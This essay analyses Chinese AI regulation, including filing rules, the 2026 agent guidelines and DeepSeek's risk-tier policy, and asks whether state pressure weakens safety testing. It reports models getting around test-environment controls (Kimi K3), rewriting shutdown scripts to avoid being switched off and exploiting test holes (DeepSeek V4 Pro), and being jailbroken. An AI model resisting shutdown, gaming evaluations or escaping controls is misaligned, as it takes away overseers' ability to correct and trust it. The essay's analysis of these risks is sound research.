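The hold delayed rollout far more than it slowed capability gains, because developers could keep training while they waited. They lost months of revenue and of information about how people used their products, and the uncertainty probably made investors more cautious. These losses may have slowed later models a little, but there is no good estimate of how much.

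### How filing works

Under the 2023 rules, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and filing. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. A technical standard from early 2024 lists 31 risks the developer has to test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial offences and violations of personal rights.

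The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on a sample of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

These tests check what a model writes. They can detect banned political answers, but they were not designed to detect an agent that copies files without permission or a model that behaves well only during tests.

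At first, filing worked almost like a licence. The CAC cleared small groups of companies, and outsiders could not tell exactly what standard they had met. From 2024, developers could work towards published criteria, and an app built on a model that had already passed could use a simpler local registration. The CAC counted 302 services that had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and another 105 apps that had used the simpler procedure. But filing remains compulsory (Sellers, *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*, 2026).

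The current speed of approval is harder to establish. Headlines in Yicai show that Shanghai announced at least 38 newly filed services in four notices between 1 June and 9 September 2026. That is 11 or 12 a month, but it doesn't show how long each developer had waited. For a queue of fairly steady length, the wait is

average wait = services in the queue / services approved per month

At 11.5 approvals a month, a queue of 23 services would mean a two-month wait, and a queue of 69 would mean six months. The length of Shanghai's queue is not public.

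The effect of an approval wait also depends on what the developer does in the meantime. Suppose a developer needs six months to build each model and two months to get it approved. The table shows when each model reaches the public, counting from the month the developer finishes the first one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
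| Developer starts the next model at once | Month 2 | Month 8 | Month 14 | Month 20 |
| Developer waits for approval before starting | Month 2 | Month 10 | Month 18 | Month 26 |

A developer with enough money to keep training releases every model two months late. But a developer that needs revenue or user feedback from one model before it can start training the next is eight months late by the fourth. The same procedure can therefore hurt a small start-up much more than Alibaba or Tencent.

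Foreign companies may face much longer delays. Apple released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. The CAC announced its registration for iPhones in China in July 2026, almost 21 months later. Apple will reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba there (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Registration for tablets and laptops followed in November, and Apple planned the first consumer release, on iPhones, for December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops*).

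Filing can't explain the whole delay, because Apple also had to find Chinese partners and adapt its product. Apple still needed about five months after the iPhone registration to prepare the release. Still, the case shows that a popular product from one of the world's largest companies can stay out of the Chinese market for more than two years while AI Plus promotes AI phones.

### The May 2026 opinions on AI agents

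On 8 May 2026, two months after the rush to install OpenClaw, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued China's first national policy framework for AI agents. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists three risks of agents' autonomy and wide permissions: privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour.

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the framework in full. The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Even when the agent decides alone, the user should have the right to know and the final say.

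The agencies do not assign any particular decision to these classes. When someone books a trip, for example, the agent might compare flights on its own and ask before it pays, while only the user can decide whether to send a copy of a passport. If the agent has to ask four times during a ten-minute job, and the user takes 15 minutes to answer each time, the job takes 70 minutes. A company that wants a faster product can ask for broad permission at the start, but then the user authorises actions without knowing what they will be.

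The agencies also divide agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses to allow, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies are to assess their own compliance and report information, while platforms and industry bodies set further rules.

An office agent can still do serious damage, as some OpenClaw users found. The risk depends on the agent's permissions as well as the sector.

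The same document lists 19 uses the agencies want to encourage, many in fields where a mistake could do great harm. They want agents to help doctors diagnose patients and plan treatment, detect credit card fraud, dispatch electricity, review evidence for courts and help officials approve applications. They also want agents to write software, run factory schedules and guide public opinion online. The agencies don't define a sensitive sector, but filing and recalls could plausibly apply to a large share of these uses.

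This could slow rollout in some places and speed it up in others. A hospital that has hesitated because the rules are unclear may buy an agent once a regulator has tested it. A start-up that could have sold the same agent without testing will get to market later.

The CAC has more power than any other regulator to hold agents back, but it has tied its policy on them to a rollout target. It presents the opinions as a concrete measure for carrying out AI Plus, and its Q&A repeats the target of more than 70% penetration by 2027.

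### Are the agent rules binding?

The opinions on agents do not by themselves bind companies. They have no starting date or penalties, and most of the text lists things for officials and industry to "develop", "explore" or "improve". Xinhua's official English report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them guidelines.

Some secondary accounts describe the agent opinions as law. Nair, in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, writes that China brought "two binding regulations" into effect on 15 July 2026 and counts the opinions as one of them. But that is the effective date of a separate set of measures on AI companions, so Nair seems to have conflated the two.

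Reuters makes a smaller mistake in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), carried by the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times. It reports that the guidelines "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the bilingual text published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the agencies call for the development of tools that can do this, but they don't require any company to use them.

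Parts of the opinions could still become binding. The agencies support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and a regulator could require filing or recalls in its own sector. Existing rules on algorithms, data protection and cybersecurity also apply to agents, according to the law firm Reed Smith. An agent that offers generative AI to the public may need filing whatever its sector.

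The measures on AI companions are binding. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers must undergo safety assessments, take measures against addiction, and give minors and older people stronger protection. Latham & Watkins add that these duties come on top of existing ones, such as algorithm filing.

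The measures limit companionship apps, even though the State Council had named them among the products AI Plus should promote. The limits may delay some of these apps or make them less profitable, but they are unlikely to affect the training of frontier models much, because a developer can earn money from many other products.

### What happened to the general AI law?

China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government's 2017 plan had called for initial AI laws by 2025, and in 2023 the State Council said it would work towards a national law.

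Officials have promised several times in 2026 to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. On 11 May, the State Council's annual legislative plan called for faster work on such a law, for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's own plan of the same day was less definite. It listed AI among the projects for research and drafting, with a review only if circumstances allow, as Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reports. The NDRC promised faster progress on 31 July, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and again on 3 November. Between those dates, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into such a law. No official draft is publicly known.

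Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends writing narrow rules before a general AI law in an interview with Legal Daily. He says AI's uses differ so much that a general law could end up as a list of vague principles, while narrow rules can deal with a specific problem quickly. In his view, lawmakers should wait until they understand the technology, its uses and the results of existing regulation. Cities and provinces are also experimenting with their own AI laws, which Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes as a way to explore what future national safety rules could contain.

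A general law would not necessarily slow AI down. Zhi wants it to put innovation first, and he considers unclear rules on data the greatest legal obstacle to the industry. A law that made it easier to use training data legally could help developers build stronger models. He also wants regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

But Zhi would also move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-level law. This would matter because a Chinese ministry can attach only limited penalties to its own rules. He would clarify who is liable among a system's developers, providers and users. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed with him, wants firm safety limits with some room for trial and error within them.

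At the November briefing, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. If these cover training, they could apply to models that have not been offered to the public, which the filing system does not cover. Caixin's report of the briefing includes no such detail. Until the standards are published, developers avoid any new duties they might create, but also lack the clearer data rules that Zhi thinks they need most.

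### What a count of policy changes can show

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) seems to directly measure whether Chinese AI policy has become looser or tighter. It compares pairs of government directives, each a paragraph from a policy document, to determine whether both concern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one.

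Experts labelled 1,000 pairs of directives on many subjects. The researchers trained an open language model, Qwen3-14B, on these labels and used it to sort about 66,000 pairs of AI-related directives issued between 1980 and 2024. Of the 65,311 pairs from the Xi Jinping era, the model found 4,360 in which both directives concerned the same policy.

| What the later directive did | Pairs under Xi | Share of related pairs |
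|---|---|---|
| Continued the policy | 3,109 | 71.3% |
| Broadened it | 1,147 | 26.3% |
| Narrowed it | 86 | 2.0% |
| Reversed it | 18 | 0.4% |

There were about 13 broadenings for every narrowing, compared with fewer than four under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao (36 broadenings and 10 narrowings).

This does not show that Beijing favours speed, because "broadening" includes stricter obligations as well as wider coverage and more money. A new subsidy for AI companies and a new safety test would both count as broadening. "Narrowing" includes relaxed obligations, so a directive that made filing easier would count as narrowing even though it helped companies launch sooner.

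In one of the study's examples, Guangdong province had introduced special electricity prices for steelmakers, and in 2011 it stopped applying them to a few named companies. The experts labelled this a narrowing because the policy now covered fewer firms. If the special prices were higher than normal, as they usually are in such schemes, the change lowered those firms' production costs.

Chang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI policy has not tightened steadily, contrary to what Western media often suggest. Their numbers don't settle this, because a government could produce a long series of broadenings by adding either obligations or subsidies every year. To tell these apart, researchers would have to count obligations and support separately.

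The labels are also uncertain. Two experts who labelled the same 119 pairs agreed on 75.6% of them. The researchers correct this for chance with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported κ of 0.527 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 48% of the pairs. In 20 cases, both experts thought that a later directive had continued, broadened or narrowed the earlier one, but they agreed on which in only 7. The trained model agreed with the expert labels about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so much of this uncertainty applies to its labels too.

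A small error rate could also greatly inflate the count of broadenings because so many pairs are unrelated. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of about 61,000 unrelated pairs as broadenings, that would add about 610 false cases, more than half of the 1,147. The real error rate for AI policy is unknown. The data also end before the AI Plus opinions and the agent rules, so the study can't show how either changed the balance.

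### Is the power to halt a release a real restraint?

The text of the rules suggests they leave frontier training largely free. Developers need approval to offer a service to the public, and most of the tests concern the service's content. None of these rules limits the compute a developer may use for training or requires permission to start a training run. Geopolitechs sums up the government's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way".

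Many Chinese experts also doubt that agents could escape control in the way some American researchers fear. According to Geopolitechs, they think such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, and that people can still cap an agent's compute and credit, restrict its access or shut it down. An official who believes this has little reason to restrict training in advance. But these controls on agents work only if someone uses them and the agent can't get around them.

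Others could answer that the written rules matter less than the state's readiness to act. In 2023, the CAC held back an entire industry before its rules on generative AI had taken effect. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the office for reviewing foreign investment blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. This happened in 2026, just over two weeks before the government issued the agent opinions. The decision concerned ownership rather than the release of a model, but it shows that the state will overrule an AI company when it sees a security interest.

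The CAC can hold back a model, but doing so would slow rollout more reliably than capability gains. The developer could keep training its next model and use the unreleased one to help. It would lose revenue, though, so a long hold would eventually hurt its research too. Stopping training would take a different kind of order, perhaps one that cut off compute or electricity, and none of the AI rules described here provides for that.

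A regulator can order a company to recall a medical agent from hospitals, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people all over the world have already downloaded. To be effective, it would have to step in before the developer published the weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both published the weights of leading models.

Using the power would also have much greater downsides than in 2023, because hundreds of millions of people in China now use generative AI, some developers have shareholders, and officials have AI adoption targets to meet. Still, the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 showed that China's leaders will accept large economic losses when they think their control is at stake.

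The threat of another hold may matter little to a developer planning its next model. If the developer sees a 5% chance each year of a hold as long as the one in 2023, about 5.5 months, the expected delay is 0.05 × 5.5 ≈ 0.28 months, or about 8 days a year. That is too little to change a training schedule, but the developer still has a good reason to avoid whatever might trigger a hold.

Nobody outside the government knows exactly what would make the authorities stop a release. They have published no compute or capability threshold for doing so, and no list of incidents that would lead to it. Political content is the most likely trigger, because the filing system is built around services that can sway public opinion. A model that spread banned material to millions of people would threaten what the CAC guards most closely. A fatal mistake by an AI agent in a hospital would more probably lead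 to a recall of that product alone.

Hacking ability is another plausible reason for the state to block a model's release. In September 2026, state security minister Chen Yixin warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. If a Chinese developer published the weights of an equally capable model, China's adversaries could use it too, so the security services would have a strong reason to stop the release.

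China's AI safety framework also addresses loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no measurable point at which a developer has to stop. The version released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A new version a year later added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle.

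In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which may have been an early warning. China is not publicly known to have issued any order against Moonshot afterwards. Officials may have spoken to the company in private, or they may not regard an escape during a foreign test as serious enough to act on.

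## Does the pressure affect safety work inside Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have published more safety work since the AI Plus campaign began, although pressure to move fast could make them test their models less. DeepSeek reportedly kept its risk tests secret in 2025. In late 2026 it paid for an outside assessment and published a policy that could stop it from offering its strongest models for download. This growth counts against the idea that state goals crowd out safety work altogether, but it doesn't prove that the pressure is harmless, because developers might have done even more with less pressure.

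### How speed could cost safety

The worry is that state goals bring money, contracts or official favour to developers whose models come out early or spread widely, so managers release models sooner or move staff and chips from testing to products. Testers would then find fewer faults, and more would reach users.

Suppose a model has 100 serious faults, and testers find 30% of the remaining ones each week. After four weeks, 24 faults are left, compared with 49 after two weeks, so halving the test period doubles the number that reach users.

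Each step in the argument can fail. A city that buys shares in a developer gives it money that could pay for testers as well as chips. A rollout target may not affect a model's release date, because a steelworks can use a model that its developer tested and released a year ago. The argument is stronger for products that other companies and public bodies build on a model, such as the systems hospitals installed within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release.

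### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety as a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

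A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with a chance of 1/n when all teams are alike. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal, which gives:

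s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes all possible precautions.

For two developers with μ = 1 and e = 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. Neither developer can do better by changing its level of care alone, because with more care it would win too rarely and with less it would cause too many disasters. With five developers, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of a disaster rises to 80%.

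The paper has no subsidies in it, but they are easy to add. Suppose a government pays a prize b to whoever releases first, and the winner keeps it even after a disaster. Winning is now worth se + b more than losing, and the same reasoning gives:

s = (μ/n − b) / e

With a prize of 0.1, a tenth of the value of a safe AI, both developers lower their safety from 0.5 to 0.4. Each still wins half the time because both cut safety by the same amount. The AI arrives a little sooner, and the chance of a disaster is 60%.

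The conditions of a payment can matter as much as its size. If the winner has to return the prize after a disaster, the developers in this example go back to 0.5, because the prize then makes only a safe win more valuable. Safety rises if the government pays all developers in proportion to their precautions, whether or not they win.

| Payment, worth at most 0.1 | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
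|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| For releasing first, kept after a disaster | 0.4 | 60% |
| For releasing first, returned after a disaster | 0.5 | 50% |
| To each developer, in proportion to its safety | 0.6 | 40% |

Longgang's proposed payments for completing filing and passing device safety tests come closest to the last row, but they are tiny, and filing mostly concerns a model's output.

More surprisingly, the chance of a disaster in the example without a prize rises from 50% to 67% if both developers know exactly how capable they and their rival are. The leader can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead, and it gives up almost all of them when the two are nearly level.

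### How well does the model fit Chinese developers?

The information result fits Chinese developers uncomfortably well. They watch the same leaderboards, and several publish their weights and methods, so each has a good idea of how far ahead or behind it is.

The model's assumption of a single winner fits this market poorly. DeepSeek went 15 months between R1 and V4 without dropping out of the market, and customers can change models in an afternoon. A developer that comes second by a month still earns money, so it has less reason to take risks than a team in the model does.

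Open weights also lower e, because a company can download a rival's model and build on it. If e is 0.5 instead of 1, two developers take every precaution even in a race. But adding the prize of 0.1 lowers safety from 1 to 0.8, so a subsidy for speed can create a danger that competition alone would not.

In the model, a disaster ruins the team that causes it, but an AI agent that deletes a stranger's files does its developer little harm. Developers therefore have less reason to prevent everyday faults than the formula implies.

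The effect of the pressure also depends heavily on how far precautions set a developer back. If a full round of tests takes two weeks and rival models come out months apart, skipping the tests will rarely decide who is first. That corresponds to a high μ, for which the formula gives full safety. Quicker and cheaper tests would further reduce the temptation to skip them. Withholding a finished model's weights or removing a dangerous ability from it sets a developer back far more than two weeks, and DeepSeek has now written rules for these decisions.

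### What did DeepSeek promise in December 2026?

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng Qian 程茜, 2026) describes the summary in detail. The company names four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each one, its testers ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger enough.

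DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | How the model compares | Condition for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, approval by the ethics committee |
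| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis must show a documented margin of safety |

In DeepSeek's risk management policy, a red line is a level of risk that the company will not accept. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy takes its red-line categories from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The news site ifeng reports in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) that DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is too high.

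DeepSeek approves online services and model downloads separately. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that this is because the filters DeepSeek runs on its own servers are not included when someone downloads the weights. DeepSeek therefore has to turn those filters off when it tests any model it plans to publish.

A model's tier depends on how it compares with its rivals, so it can drop to a lower tier without becoming any less capable. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 65 on a test of hacking, the strongest open-weight model scores 60, and the frontier is at 85. The new model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval.

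This is somewhat reasonable, because a criminal who can already download the stronger model gains little from the weaker one. DeepSeek also promises to record how much a release adds to the total risk. But even the least careful developer anywhere can relax DeepSeek's requirements by publishing first. The arrangement also gives DeepSeek a reason to let someone else release first, whereas a prize for early release would encourage it to move faster.

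L3 may rarely apply for now, because a Chinese model months behind the best American ones would reach the frontier tier only if it were unusually strong in one field. The strictest rule would start to matter just as China caught up, when publishing the weights would bring the most prestige and be hardest to give up.

Even then, the tiers would hold back a release, but training could continue. Liu Xiaojie reports that Anthropic has delayed training itself, postponing the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. DeepSeek's policy does affect training in one way. Cheng Qian reports that the company promises to check and filter its training data.

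The committee that approves L2 releases has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and Liu Xiaojie reports that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it sees a need. People whose work depends on a launch will therefore help decide whether to delay it. Liu doubts that companies will keep self-imposed commitments that conflict with their commercial interests. Cheng Qian says nobody has settled how to measure a margin of safety.

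### What did outside testers find?

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek had its first major public examination by an assessor it had hired. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the August version of DeepSeek's largest model. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment is less independent than a government test because DeepSeek chose the assessor and Concordia AI helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines.

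The testers reached the model through its online interface, with and without extra guardrails. They compared it with the April version, two Chinese rivals (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The tested model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every field. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It scored above the human expert baseline on some biology tests and could help with practical laboratory problems.

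The most worrying result came from the tests for loss of control. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. The model had little ability to copy or improve itself, or to act in secret for long, so it could not have done much after avoiding shutdown. The result still shows a weakness in sorting models by capability. Based on Concordia AI's findings, this model would probably fall into L1, DeepSeek's most permissive tier, because it is less capable than the best open models.

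The 40% figure may not reflect how the model would behave at work, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised shutdown tests as tests. This recognition might lead it to behave better than it otherwise would, or to treat the exercise as a puzzle in which the aim is to stay on. The testers also saw it look up answers or exploit holes in the test environment instead of solving the task.

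The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used adaptive jailbreaks, prompts that they kept adjusting until its safeguards failed. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, depending on the field. People who use DeepSeek's own service benefit from such guardrails, but those who download the weights have to add their own, which someone planning a crime will not do.

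Concordia AI also found that safety had improved substantially since the April version. DeepSeek made this improvement in under four months, during a year of heavy competition and official targets. However, Concordia AI published its results more than three months after the date in the model's name, so the report could do more to help users and improve the next version than to inform the decision to release this one.

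Such scores measure the finished model, so they can't show how many people DeepSeek had working on safety, or whether a manager refused a request for another month of tests. A poor result could come from haste, but also from lack of skill or a decision to accept the risk.

Measures of openness are an even less direct guide to safety. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek scores zero for explaining how it acquires training data, although it had said that one of its base models used only web pages and e-books. A developer can be secretive about its data and still test its models well, or the reverse. DeepSeek now promises to publish a model card with each release, including a summary of its safety tests and its reasons for releasing the model. If it keeps that promise, outsiders will be able to compare its safety testing from one release to the next.

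### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

Moonshot made a more concrete sacrifice when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, saying it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It had cut back data on hacking before it released the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This suits an open-weight model better than a filter does, because an ability the model never learned is harder to restore than one a filter blocks.

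Moonshot did this while rivals were gaining on it. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) notes that newer models from Zhipu and DeepSeek had moved up the leaderboards since July. If developers were simply racing, we would expect them to drop precautions at that point. But Moonshot may have given up little, because British and American testers had already found K3 well behind the best models at hacking, and few paying customers want a model for hacking.

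Moonshot also planned to publish the weights on 4 November, 11 days after the launch. A delay like this lets a developer see how people misuse a model and correct it before the weights are public, though Moonshot may have had other reasons.

The state may even have encouraged the change. China's state security minister had warned in September about American models' hacking skills, and a company that planned to publish its weights would have had good reason to take note. Foreign customers and governments had the same worry, so the timing is consistent with several motives.

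### Is state pressure the cause?

Direct evidence that state goals harmed safety would have to come from inside the developers. For example, a tester might describe managers cutting the testing schedule to meet an official deadline, or a contract might show that a fund would pay only if a model launched by a certain date. Without such testimony or documents, the link between AI Plus and a skipped test is an inference.

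A launch date alone is poor evidence that political pressure affected safety work. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, the day Xi Jinping attended the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, but any company would like to launch at its industry's biggest event. Moonshot also had a commercial opening. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's strongest models a month earlier. Showing that the conference reduced safety work would require knowing Moonshot's original launch date and which tests it dropped.

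The authorities seem to have influenced what developers disclose. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) cites a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models' risks to public safety and social stability. The report relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not comment. Experts said that Beijing's scrutiny leads companies to keep such findings confidential. If so, the state's concern about public order, rather than pressure to move faster, weakened safety work, because other developers can't learn from unpublished results.

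Official scrutiny can also produce disclosure. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that DeepSeek described how it filters training data, and warned of hallucinations and abuse, while Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry. This information was safe to publish. By late 2026, DeepSeek was letting Concordia AI publish more sensitive findings, much closer to an admission that a model could help someone attack a power grid.

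Commercial competition alone could explain rushed testing. Stanford HAI describes government support as substantial but not the only reason for the success of Chinese open-weight models, and says it is uncertain whether developers can build a lasting business on them. A company in that position has to win users quickly, whatever the State Council wants. American developers work under different national goals, yet *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have had incidents similar to Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment.

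Testing a model can take far less compute than training it, which weakens scarce compute as an explanation for skipped tests. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. Running 5,000 agent tasks of a million tokens each on a model with 50 billion active parameters would therefore take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.005% of a training run of 10²⁵. A hundred times as much testing would use 0.5%. Fixing the faults that tests find can take much more compute, especially if the developer has to train the model again, so a chip shortage is a better excuse for leaving a known fault in place than for not testing.

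Skilled people may be harder to find than chips. A small company that needs the same engineers to build its next model, serve paying customers and run safety tests will neglect some of that work, and state funding can't quickly produce experts in such a new field.

These explanations predict different changes in test periods. If official goals were the main cause, test periods should shrink before state deadlines and events, and more at developers with state shareholders. If competition were the main cause, they should shrink after a rival's release. Developers could easily report the length of each test period on their model cards, which would reveal more about the cause than another round of safety scores.

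### Can public buyers make AI safer?

State pressure could also help safety. Chinese officials often ask for AI that is "safe and controllable", and a hospital or ministry that takes this seriously can refuse to buy anything else. Developers would then earn money from security work that private customers might not pay for.

In his Shanghai speech, Xi voiced support for open source, followed by a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that many listeners noticed the support but missed the call. Webster traces the pairing to a 2014 statement by Xi that security and development depend on each other. China's rules on generative AI repeat the idea. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance security and development for open-weight models.

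How developers respond depends on what the buyer wants. A city worried about security wants to keep intruders out of its systems and keep its data in China. A city worried about content wants a chatbot that won't embarrass the Communist Party. "Controllable" often means that China controls the technology, and a developer can meet that requirement by using domestic chips and a local server. A model can meet all of these demands and still rewrite its shutdown script to avoid being turned off.

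Some security work also helps with misalignment. Limiting an agent's permissions and logging its every action makes it harder for an outsider to hijack the agent and for the agent to pursue a goal of its own. In its plan for software, MIIT asks for such records. Content control, the main subject of the filing tests, helps much less.

The distinction between checking political content and testing for deception will matter more if Beijing grows confident. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Chinese technology policy has followed a cycle since 2017, in which leaders loosen control when they feel behind and want growth, then reassert it when they feel strong, often through ideological measures. Under tighter control, a developer would hire more people to check its models' political answers. It could spend much more on "safety" without getting better at detecting a model that deceives its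 testers.

### Does early use expose faults while they are small?

Supporters of fast rollout can argue that real use is the best test. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 2,000 tasks has only an 18% chance of showing it. In 100,000 tasks at real companies, it will appear about ten times. Engineers would rather find such a fault in a booking agent today than in a much stronger model that runs a port.

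That works only if someone notices and tells the developer. If users report one case in a hundred, there is only about a 10% chance that any of those ten failures will be reported. Security faults are easier to notice, because a victim may find money or data missing. Banned political answers come to light fastest, because any user can take a screenshot and the authorities care.

Misalignment is the hardest problem to find through early use. Users have no reason to complain about an agent that quietly exaggerates its results, particularly if their bonuses depend on those results. A model may also lack the skill to act on a bad tendency. DeepSeek's model, for example, rewrote shutdown scripts but could hardly copy itself. Years of harmless use would then be weak evidence that a more skilled successor with the same tendency was safe. To learn from early use, developers would have to search the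 logs for such behaviour before anyone was hurt.

Developers also need to be able to fix the problems they find. A company that runs its model as an online service can correct it overnight for every user. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research group FAR.AI, points out that nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that are already in use. Once someone shares a way around the safeguards, it keeps working on those copies indefinitely. Developers can learn from early use of an open model how to build the next one, but attackers learn from it too and can keep using the old model.
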